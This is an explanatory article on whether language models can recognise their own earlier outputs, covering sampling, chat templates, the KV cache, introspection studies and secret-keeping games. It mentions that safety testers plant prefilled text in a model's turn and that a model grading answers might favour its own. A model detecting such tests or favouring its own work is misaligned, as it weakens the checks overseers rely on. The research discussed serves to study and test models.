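# Do language models remember and recognise their own past outputs?

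## How a language model writes, and what recognising its own words could mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program picks one piece and adds it to the end, and the network runs again on the longer text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write this way, whether they are producing a one-word answer or a long computer program. Because each piece comes from a new run of the same network, it is not obvious what a model could remember about writing the earlier pieces, or whether it could tell its own writing from someone else's.

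People already ask chatbots whether they wrote a particular text. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may make up its answer to "Did you write this essay?" and that such answers are not reliable evidence of authorship. The question also matters to researchers. Developers use models to grade other models' answers, and a grader that recognised its own work might favour it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) set out to examine this concern. Safety testers often insert text into a model's earlier replies to see how it continues, and these tests are much less useful if the model can tell that the text was inserted.

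### One reply, token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If a user types "Name a colour" and the model replies "Red.", the reply consists of three tokens: the word, the full stop and an invisible marker that ends the message. The model produces each token with a separate forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to probabilities.

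The input to the first pass is the context, meaning all the text the model receives, here the user's request and any instructions before it. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, University of Sydney, 2026) studied Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 64 layers. At each token position, a layer first uses attention to gather information from that position and earlier ones, drawing more on some than on others. It then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. The weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what each layer computes. They stay the same throughout a conversation, so the model learns nothing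 lasting by writing a reply.

At the end of the stack the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), the scores are $z = f(x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

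$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting outside the network that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model gives "Blue" 60%, "Red" 30% and "Green" 10%. The same scores yield roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at $T = 0.5$, and 47%, 33% and 19% at $T = 2$. The program then draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities.

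Suppose the program draws "Red". It appends the word to the context and runs the model a second time, on the request plus "Red". The model now puts most of its probability on a full stop. The third pass yields the end marker, and the program stops.

The only thing this loop adds to the text is the token. The context for the second pass contains the word "Red" and no trace of the fact that "Blue" had been twice as likely, or that a random draw settled the matter. Had somebody typed "Red" into the transcript by hand, the text would look exactly the same. (Implementations do keep some intermediate results from earlier positions, the KV cache, to save recomputing them. Whether that store amounts to a memory of the choice is a separate question.)

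### How the network gets a part to play

Training comes in two stages. During pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the pretraining text is fixed beforehand, so the model's predictions never affect the text it is given next. Pretraining therefore gives the model no incentive to recognise its own outputs.

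Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on conversations, usually only on the assistant's messages, by having it imitate good replies or by rewarding replies that score well. People disagree about what this does to the model, which bears on what the "self" in self-recognition refers to. On one view, which the writer Janus set out in 2022 and Murray Shanahan later developed, a pretrained model is a simulator that can play any character in its data, and post-training merely selects one of them, the Assistant. G. and Lindsey raise the possibility that enough training in a single role changes the model's relation to that role.

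A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. A chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or system for standing instructions), and joins them into one sequence, adding special markers to show where messages begin or end and which role each belongs to. The markers are a convention and differ between models, even between two built from the same base model. Many templates end with a marker that opens a new assistant message. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

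Whoever assembles the context decides which marker goes where. In commercial services that is often the customer's own program, which keeps the conversation and resends all of it with each request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, tells them to handle conversations this way. It also mentions that a router or a fallback may switch models partway through, and that another company's model can take a turn. The assistant marker therefore identifies a role in the conversation, which usually but not necessarily matches who wrote the text.

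A prefill is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. The everyday use is harmless. A developer who wants structured data starts the reply with an opening bracket and a field name, and the model continues from there, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. Technically, prefilling only requires leaving off the marker that would have ended the message.

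The same trick lets a researcher present a model with text it did not write as if it were the model's own earlier output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) does this in three places, planting reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a new question from the user. Such text is off-policy, meaning that it came from a source other than the model in its present setting, while text the model sampled itself in that setting is on-policy. Outsiders can no longer run every such experiment on every commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilling, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature but the default.

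### What a "yes" could rest on

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. If the user then asked "Did you write this poem?" and the model said yes, the answer would be correct, but the model could have arrived at it in at least four ways that have little in common.

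One possible meaning of "yes" is that the model has access to the computation that produced the poem. Its answer would then depend on the internal states that led to each word. Of the four meanings, this is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by remembering that they did something. A fluent account of the writing doesn't prove that the model has this access. When Gemini described its process, it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to mimicry of the way human writers talk.

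How strict to be about "access" is a matter of dispute. Comșa and Shanahan accept any accurate report that the internal state in question helped to cause, even if the cause runs through the text. On their account, a model that rereads its recent replies, finds them predictable and correctly concludes that its temperature is low has introspected in a minimal sense. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to so light a definition. They require a process more reliable than any that a third party could use at equal or lower computing cost, and an outsider can read the same replies. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asks for four things:

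- The report is accurate.
- It would have been different had the internal state been different.
- The influence of the state on the report stays inside the network and does not pass through the text the model has written.
- The model represents the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, so that the report is more than an impulse spilling over into words.

The strict reading is more useful for the poem. On the loose reading, a model that infers from its wording how the poem must have been written already has access to the computation, so "access to the computation" would mean nothing more than careful reading.

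A test can provide evidence of access in the strict sense only if cues in the input are not enough to solve it, a condition set out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). The most direct way to meet this condition is to change the model's internal states while leaving every token the same. In concept injection, for instance, an experimenter adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations. If the model's answer about who wrote a passage then changes, the wording of the passage cannot be the reason. Singh and colleagues caution that the model might only be detecting that something is unusual, which is less than detecting a fact about its own states.

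Suppose the user opens a new conversation a week later and pastes the poem in. The computation is gone and nothing marks the poem as the assistant's. A model could still answer correctly by recognising its own style, much as an editor might guess who wrote an unsigned piece. It might rely on favourite words and rhythms, or on perplexity, which is low when a text consists of tokens the model would have found likely. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recognition in this sense, as recognising one's own traces "without contextual memory". This requires no privileged access, so a different model, or a simple statistical classifier with enough samples, could in principle recognise the model's style as well or better.

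The evidence on style comes from blind authorship tests. St. Amand and colleagues show a model one text and ask whether the model wrote it, or show it two texts and ask which one it wrote. Such tests need plenty of texts by other authors, because a model that always says yes would score perfectly on a set of only its own texts. They also need to control for quality and length, since a model might claim whichever text is better or longer.

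The tester must also decide who counts as the author. St. Amand and colleagues note that "self" could mean the same instance, the same family of models or AI in general, and a model might succeed under one definition but fail under another. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) proposes instead that the self a model recognises, to the extent that it has one, is the Assistant character.

In the original conversation, the model has a much easier way to identify the poem as its own. The poem sits in a message with the assistant marker in front of it, so the model can answer "yes" from that label without considering the poem. This is a sensible policy, since the label is nearly always right and, as the Sydney group, Li and colleagues, observe, a deployed model's context is its record of what it wrote. But the same policy would also produce a "yes" for a Tennyson poem that somebody had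 inserted into the assistant's turn. To isolate the effect of the label, the Sydney group put the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. Only the role markers change, so any difference in the answers must come from them. The test works even with texts the model didn't write, which indicates how different reading the label is from recognising authorship.

A model may also have general knowledge of how it tends to behave. It has learned that it is an assistant, that assistants write poems on request, and perhaps that its own poems about animals tend to contain tidy couplets and praise for ancient wisdom. "Yes" is a reasonable inference from these premises. The same knowledge can also lead to a "no", as in Wang and colleagues' example of a model that reasons "Gemini wouldn't say that". Such knowledge is similar to recognising style, but it exists before any poem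 does, so a tester can ask about it without showing the model a text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes two such designs. Betley and colleagues train a model towards some tendency, such as taking risks, and ask it to describe itself. Binder and colleagues ask a model to predict its own behaviour, and compare its predictions with those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour.

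Most tests leave more than one of these routes open. An ordinary conversation leaves all four open, so a "yes" there is weak evidence. Pasting the poem into a user message in a new chat removes the label and the original computation but leaves style and general self-knowledge. With a prefill, the label favours "yes", while the missing computation, the foreign style and the model's knowledge of its own habits may each favour "no". If a model disowns planted text, its answer therefore depends on something other than the label, but finding out what requires further controls. Wang and colleagues try to exclude general self-knowledge by asking about minor preferences that the model's public character does not determine, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. Even then, planted text that argues for the opposite preference may seem odd to the model because of the opinion it expresses,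 regardless of who wrote it.

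## What passes from one token to the next

To remember writing a poem, a model would need some record of the writing to last until the user asked about it. Only two things carry over from one forward pass to the next: the token the program sampled and the KV cache, which holds the network's results from earlier positions. People disagree about whether the cache counts as memory, but knowing what the network stores there resolves much of the disagreement.

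### Inside one pass

The residual stream at a position starts with little more than the identity of the current token. Later layers can use what earlier ones added, so the model can work through a calculation in several steps within a single pass, without writing anything down. The number of layers limits how many steps it can take.

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic examined what the stream contains along the way, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. Adding a little of that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at once or later in the text. To find the directions, the researchers measured how small changes at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affect the final-layer vectors at that position and later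 ones, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an intermediate vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in this list at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone is weak evidence, because anyone who looks for "spider" already expects to find it. The researchers therefore swapped the stream's component along "spider" for one along "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials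 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, describes a similar readout from Google's open 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, in which "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24.

Longer calculations spread across the network's layers. Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass. The number 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

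The stream can also hold words the model has not written yet or never writes. Given a line of verse ending in "night", the model had "fight" in its stream at the start of the next line, and ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the stream, it wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top entry at a range of layers.

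Typically about 25 of these word-like directions are active at once, in a band from roughly 38% to 92% of the network's depth. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream, but the model's reports depend heavily on them. While Sonnet 4.5 was working with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Much of what the network computes therefore seems to be unavailable for report, even while the computation is under way. The lens may exaggerate this somewhat because it only finds concepts that fit into a single token.

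### Keys and values

The next forward pass starts again at the first layer. The residual stream at the new position initially represents only the new token, and any information from earlier positions has to reach it through attention.

Take the three words "Fido is a", an example from nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, and treat each as one token. The model needs "Fido" in order to predict "dog", but the newest vector starts out with only "a". At every layer, the network multiplies the residual vector at each position $i$ by fixed matrices to produce a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It also produces a query $q$ for the newest position. Roughly, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, the query represents the information that the current token needs, a key represents what a token has to offer, and a value is the content it contributes.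 The network compares the query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Suppose the scores $q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ are 2 for "Fido" and 0 for both "is" and "a". The weights are then about 79% for "Fido" and just under 11% for each of the others. The output consists mostly of the value from "Fido", which might encode that Fido is a typical dog's name.

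Once the model has written "dog", the network doesn't have to process "Fido is a" again. No position can draw on later ones, so new tokens don't change the earlier results. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal prefix invariance. The program keeps the keys and values from earlier tokens in the KV cache. According to *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the network fills the cache for the entire prompt in one pass, then adds an entry for each token it generates.

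Each layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer produced at earlier positions. Results from layer 50 of the previous pass are already in the cache, but the new pass can't use them until it reaches layer 50. According to nostalgebraist, the network is built this way because of training. No layer has to wait for a higher layer at an earlier position, so the network can process all positions of a finished text in parallel, which makes training far quicker. Reading a text in parallel and writing it token by token are the same computation in a different order, so they fill the cache with the same keys and values.

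### Looking back through the cache

Janus argues from this wiring that people are wrong to say models cannot, even in principle, introspect on what they were doing while they wrote earlier tokens. The values are large vectors, so much of what the residual stream contained at one position can reach later ones. It can also get there by a great many routes. Information has to climb some number of layers and move along some number of positions, and it can take those steps in any order. For $n$ layers and $m$ positions, the number of routes is

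$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

This gives 3 routes for one layer and two positions, and about $3 \times 10^{46}$ for 64 layers and 100 positions.

The number of routes doesn't measure how much information a trained model sends along them, and Janus leaves open how much models use them. All the routes lead upwards through the layers and forwards through the tokens, so a result that first appears in a late layer can reach the early layers of a later pass only through the written token.

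There is some evidence that models read their earlier states. The Anthropic researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" at every token of the user's message. When the model later reported a thought, it named lightning, though it hadn't said the word earlier in the reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in a majority of trials. *Verbalizable Representations* also describes a case with nothing planted, in which the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's likeliest guess at the thought was "elephant", which the lens had shown near the top of the list while the model was still reading the prompt. The guess may have come from that earlier state, but without an intervention this is only a correlation.

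### What the text already determines

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) argue that the cache holds no private memory. This is part of their explanation of why chatbots fail at games in which they must keep a number secret. The keys and values at each position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. Randomness comes in when the program draws a token, and the draw produces only that token. They conclude that if a model decides on a number without writing it, the decision leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware.

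One way to test the dependence is to remove the cache and check whether the output changes. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, had six open models, ranging from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, write 30 tokens with and without the cache. Without it, the program ran the whole text through the network again for every new token. Under greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways. Working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

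In this test, the network didn't need its cache as long as it had the list of tokens, even though the cache for Gemma 3 4B is large enough, at 136 kilobytes per token, to look like a rich record.

Qasim and colleagues also replaced the residual vectors for a question about the language spoken in France with those for a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they made the replacement at, so its output followed from the new vectors rather than the original question.

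The models were small and the outputs short, and one related method failed. It recomputed keys and values layer by layer from the residual stream, and it reduced Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday inference, from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. Most of Gemma's layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the method didn't reproduce how those layers handle positions. Rerunning the whole text had worked on the same model, so the failure reflects a fault in the method rather than extra information in the cache.

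The internal state that a token sequence produces also identifies that sequence. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard ways of setting up and training a network, two different token sequences almost surely lead to different final vectors. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two inputs with the same vector. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the hidden vectors by working from left to right and trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the network's vector there.

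Janus's argument and the argument from determinism are compatible. In the "Name a colour" example, the model gave "Blue" a probability of 60% and "Red" 30% before the program drew "Red". Late layers at the position just before "Red" would have represented that preference, and their keys and values stay in the cache, available to the computation at later tokens. In principle, the model could use this internal state to report accurately that it had leaned towards "Blue". But the preference follows from the request and the weights, so giving the same conversation to the same model recreates it, even if a person typed "Red".

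An unwritten decision can leave a trace, as the planned rhyme "fight" did in the network's state before the model wrote it. But when the text and weights leave several options open, the model makes no choice until it writes one of them. If it gives several numbers similar probabilities and writes none of them, it hasn't chosen a number and has none to remember.

### Same tokens, same state

Suppose a model writes a poem in one conversation. In a second conversation, a program places the same poem in the assistant's turn, after the same request and with the same markers. Both conversations contain the same full sequence of tokens, $x$, so the model computes the same internal state, $S(x)$, in both. The user then asks, "Did you write this poem?" The probability of a "yes" depends only on the state and the question, so it has the same value, $r$, in both conversations.

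A tester could build an entire test from such pairs and score it by balanced accuracy, the mean of the hit rate on true cases and the correct-rejection rate on false ones. The hit rate is $r$ and the correct-rejection rate is $1-r$:

$$\frac{r + (1 - r)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The score is 50% whatever the value of $r$, and a larger model would do no better. Further training might change how often the model says "yes", but it can't make the model say "yes" more often in the conversation where that answer is true.

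What a model can do is recognise text of the kind it would write. Let $p_M(x)$ be the probability that the model would write the text in this setting and $p_O(x)$ the probability that some other source would. If either source was equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{the model wrote } x) = \frac{p_M(x)}{p_M(x) + p_O(x)}$$

If each token is on average twice as likely under the model as under the other source, 20 tokens are enough for odds of about a million to one. A model can therefore recognise its own text with near certainty without any record of having written it. This fails when the other source produces the same kind of text, for instance when somebody pastes in a reply from another copy of the same model. The two probabilities are then equal, and the formula gives one half.

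### Exceptions

The same visible text can consist of different tokens. A model might write a rare word in three pieces where the tokeniser, the program that divides typed text into tokens, would use two. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the two versions almost surely produce different states in the model. An unusual division would also be a clue that a model had sampled the word, since typed text wouldn't normally contain it. The clue is lost if the service doesn't keep the original tokens, as when a customer's program sends the conversation back as plain text and the tokeniser divides it again.

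**Hidden reasoning.** Many models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer that the user sees. If the service keeps this reasoning in the context, it accompanies a genuine reply but not a pasted one. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI's guidance describes discarding reasoning after each turn, though developers can now choose to retain it. Anthropic's interface removes it from the history on earlier Claude models and keeps it by default on newer ones. Retained reasoning makes the tokens of the two conversations differ, so someone who could copy the reasoning along with the reply would remove that difference.

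Some systems remove text but keep states that the network computed while the text was there. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains models to summarise a block of their reasoning, after which the system hides the block but keeps the keys and values of the summary. When the researchers recomputed those keys and values without the block, leaving the wording of the summaries unchanged, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes a similar effect in rolling caches, which drop old entries to make room for new ones. Information from a dropped token can remain in the states of later tokens.

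In these systems the visible text no longer determines the state, so a model could have access to information that a reader of the transcript lacks. $x$ therefore has to include every token the network has processed and a record of what the system hid and when. This is still memory of earlier text and not of having written it, because the summary's keys and values would be the same if someone else had supplied the hidden block and the system had hidden it at the same point.

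**Rounding.** Using the cache and recomputing it are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results on real hardware because computers round numbers and the order of an addition affects the rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache, using 16-bit numbers. All 31,500 pairs of outputs differed somewhere within 128 tokens. This conflicts less with the cache-deletion experiment than that count suggests, because a pair counted as different after a single changed token, and from then on the two runs were continuing different texts. In a more controlled comparison over 32 steps, the chosen token changed about 1.1% of the time, and never with 32-bit numbers. Rounding only changes the output when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, so it isn't surprising that the shorter runs of Qasim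 and colleagues, on other models and hardware, matched throughout.

Text that a model wrote token by token may therefore leave a very slightly different state from the same text read all at once. This difference is a physical trace of the writing, but it seems useless for recognising authorship. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result, down to the last bit, so the differences come from how the hardware organises the work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number of requests processed together and the number and version of the chips can all alter a model's responses. A model would have to distinguish the effect of writing from the effects of all these factors. The trace is also short-lived, because services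 reuse a stored cache between turns only when they can. Otherwise, the network processes its own reply exactly as it would a pasted one.

**Altered activations.** The derivation assumes that the state depends only on the tokens and weights. Concept injection, as in the "lightning" test, breaks this assumption by adding something to the cache that nobody could reconstruct from the transcript. Using this kind of method, Lindsey found that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and to distinguish them from text they have been given. A model with that ability could also access its past states in ordinary use, but those states would be the same whoever had written the text.

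## Games in which the model must keep a secret

When a model says it has thought of an object, a tester can check whether it has settled on a particular one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of 20 Questions to argue that it usually hasn't. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human host would pick an object and stick to it, but they argue that the chatbot makes up each answer on the spot, keeping it consistent with the earlier ones. At any point, the chatbot could still reveal any object that fits the answers so far. They call this set of possible objects a superposition, without claiming that the network represents each one internally.

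A user can test whether the chatbot has settled on an object by giving up, asking for the object, and then regenerating the reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits its earlier answers just as well. Both replies start from the same internal state, so that state can't have settled which object it was. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this argument into a classroom exercise and compares the chatbot's play to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which people play without anyone fixing an object at the start.

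Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave models ten numbers, told them to select one secretly, and asked which it was in a side conversation after every answer. GPT-4o changed the number it named after about 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. The researchers interpreted this as a drifting internal belief.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the models may have had no belief that could drift. The question adds text to the context, and the reply shows only what the model favours after reading it. In a version of the game for Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, Shkolnikov scripted the reply "DONE" after the instruction to choose, so no run could hold a choice of its own. The models later spread their answers over the ten options. When the instructions named the secret, the models gave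 it about 99.9% of the answer probability and the drift almost disappeared, so they could keep a secret that was in the context.

### The private-state theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this line of thought into a theorem. In round $t$ the user sends a message $x_t$ and the host replies $y_t$. The public history is $H_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t)$. In a *private state interactive task*, the host privately chooses a secret $s$ from a set $D$, and the rules then dictate every reply, $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. In Hangman the secret is a word, the user's message is a letter, and $R$ gives the places where the letter occurs. A *public-only chat agent* has nothing to go on but the visible conversation:

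$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The theorem states that no such agent can guarantee both of these properties:

- **Hidden-state consistency.** For some fixed $s$ in $D$, every reply equals $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$.
- **Public underdetermination.** Until the rules of the game single out the secret, at least one other candidate $s'$ also fits the history.

The proof uses a point in the game where two candidate secrets are still possible and the user asks a question that distinguishes them. Suppose the board shows "_at", the candidates are "cat" and "hat", and the user guesses C. The host must reply yes with certainty if the secret is "cat" and no with certainty if it is "hat". But the public history is the same in both cases, so the agent's distribution over replies is also the same, and one distribution can't put all its probability on two different replies.

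The theorem as worded is false, and a host that always plays "cat" is a counterexample. It answers each guess with $R(\text{cat}, H_{t-1}, x_t)$, which depends only on the public conversation, so it is a public-only agent. All its replies fit "cat", and while the board shows "_at" they also fit "hat", so it has both properties. The proof assumes that the same host, with the same history, might have had either word as its secret, but this host could only have had "cat".

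The argument does work for a secret that can vary while the visible text stays the same. Suppose a host tosses a fair coin to choose between "cat" and "hat" and keeps no record of the result. When asked whether the word contains a C, it will be right half the time however often it says yes, just as a model can only score 50% at telling its own poem from an identical pasted one. So a model without private memory can't keep a secret chosen freely or at random, but it can keep a predetermined one. The predetermined secret can still differ between games. A fixed rule could turn the exact wording of the user's opening message into a word, and the model could reapply the rule on each turn because that message stays in the context. Anyone who knew the rule could also work out the secret.

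### Secrets fixed in advance

Some models learn a secret in training, before any game begins. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one word that appears in neither its prompt nor its training dialogues. In sample dialogues for the word "gold" in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the assistant mentions Olympic victory and wedding rings. The secret is stored in the weights, so it stays available from turn to turn without any private memory.

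If an ordinary assistant hosted a guessing game, its secret number might be settled before the user had finished asking for one, because some models strongly favour particular numbers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random integer. It gave 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% when the range was 1 to 100. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities directly instead of sampling. For a number between 1 and 30, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when its reply began with "Answer: ". The base model spread its probability far more evenly.

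That doesn't follow automatically, because asking a model to say a number differs from asking it to keep one secret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the secret case on 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. After an exchange in which the assistant had supposedly thought of an integer from 1 to 10, they asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" and likewise for each number up to 10, using a separate copy of the conversation for each question. If a model had one number in mind and answered honestly, its ten rates of "yes" would add up to 1. For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they said no to nearly everything.

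An August 2024 version of GPT-4o appeared to do better, with a total of 1.085. At a low temperature it said yes to 7 about 90% of the time, roughly as if 7 were its fixed secret. But when the range was 1 to 3, its total was 2.18, so it must often have said yes to more than one number. A total near 1 is consistent with the host having a secret but doesn't prove that it has one.

### The fork test

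In their own experiment, Baldelli and colleagues used Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition while a scripted trainee asks about symptoms. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or condition. They tested five candidates that fitted everything said so far, including the revealed secret. To pass, the model had to confirm the secret it had revealed and deny the other four. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, game and memory system.

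| Game and model | Plain model | Retrieval memory (four systems) | Retained reasoning | Private notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 0–6% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 6–14% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 2–6% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 2–8% | 98% | 100% |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 0–4% | 66% | 70% |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 2–50% | 54% | 96% |
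| Patient, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 8–20% | 16% | 18% |
| Patient, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 6–28% | 82% | 56% |

The retrieval systems save facts from the conversation and return the relevant ones later. In one Hangman game, such a system saved the facts that the user wanted to guess H and had six lives, but not the secret word, because nobody had said it. With retained reasoning, the model can reread everything it wrote privately on earlier turns. The notepad in the table is a short private text. A separate step rewrites it after each reply, and the program inserts it into the next prompt. The notepad needed about a tenth as many tokens as the retained reasoning. Letting the model decide when to update the notepad generally worked less well.

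The models failed in different ways. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words as its secret. When it played a patient, it tended to deny every condition, including the one it had revealed, and GPT-OSS 20B usually did the same. In other games, a model denied the secret it had revealed and confirmed a different candidate. Qwen3 32B tended to state the patient's condition openly, which counts as a failure even if the model remembers the condition, so its low scores with a notepad are weak evidence about its memory.

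Despite the theorem, a plain model could pass the fork test every time by sticking to a favourite word from the first turn to the last. GPT-OSS 120B had a strong favourite, "planet", and GPT-OSS 20B often chose "python". The plain models still mostly failed, because of how they play and not because their architecture forces them to fail.

### Bulls and Cows

Kocakir and Ugurdag chose Bulls and Cows, a game in which a program can check every answer exactly. The host picks a number with no repeated digits, then answers each guess by saying how many digits are correct and in the right place (+) and how many are correct but in the wrong place (−).

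A small version of the game uses two-digit numbers made from 1, 2 and 3, with six possible secrets: 12, 13, 21, 23, 31 and 32. Suppose the user guesses 12 and the host answers −1. Only 23 and 31 fit, since each shares one digit with 12 but has it in the other place. The user then guesses 23. The correct answer is +2 if the secret is 23 and −1 if it is 31, so a host with no secret can give either answer and stay consistent. An answer of +1 would contradict the first answer, because it fits only 13 and 21, which have already been excluded. A host that ignored the history and answered as if all six numbers were still equally likely would contradict itself on this guess half the time.

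The full game uses five digits and no leading zero, which gives $9 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6 = 27{,}216$ possible secrets. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a player who always guesses a number that fits the answers so far. Against an honest host, the median number of candidates falls to 3,864 after one guess and 542 after two, and reaches one by the fifth. A host that ignores the history has contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and 100% by the seventh. Even a host that takes the history into account on 95% of turns contradicts itself in 12% of games.

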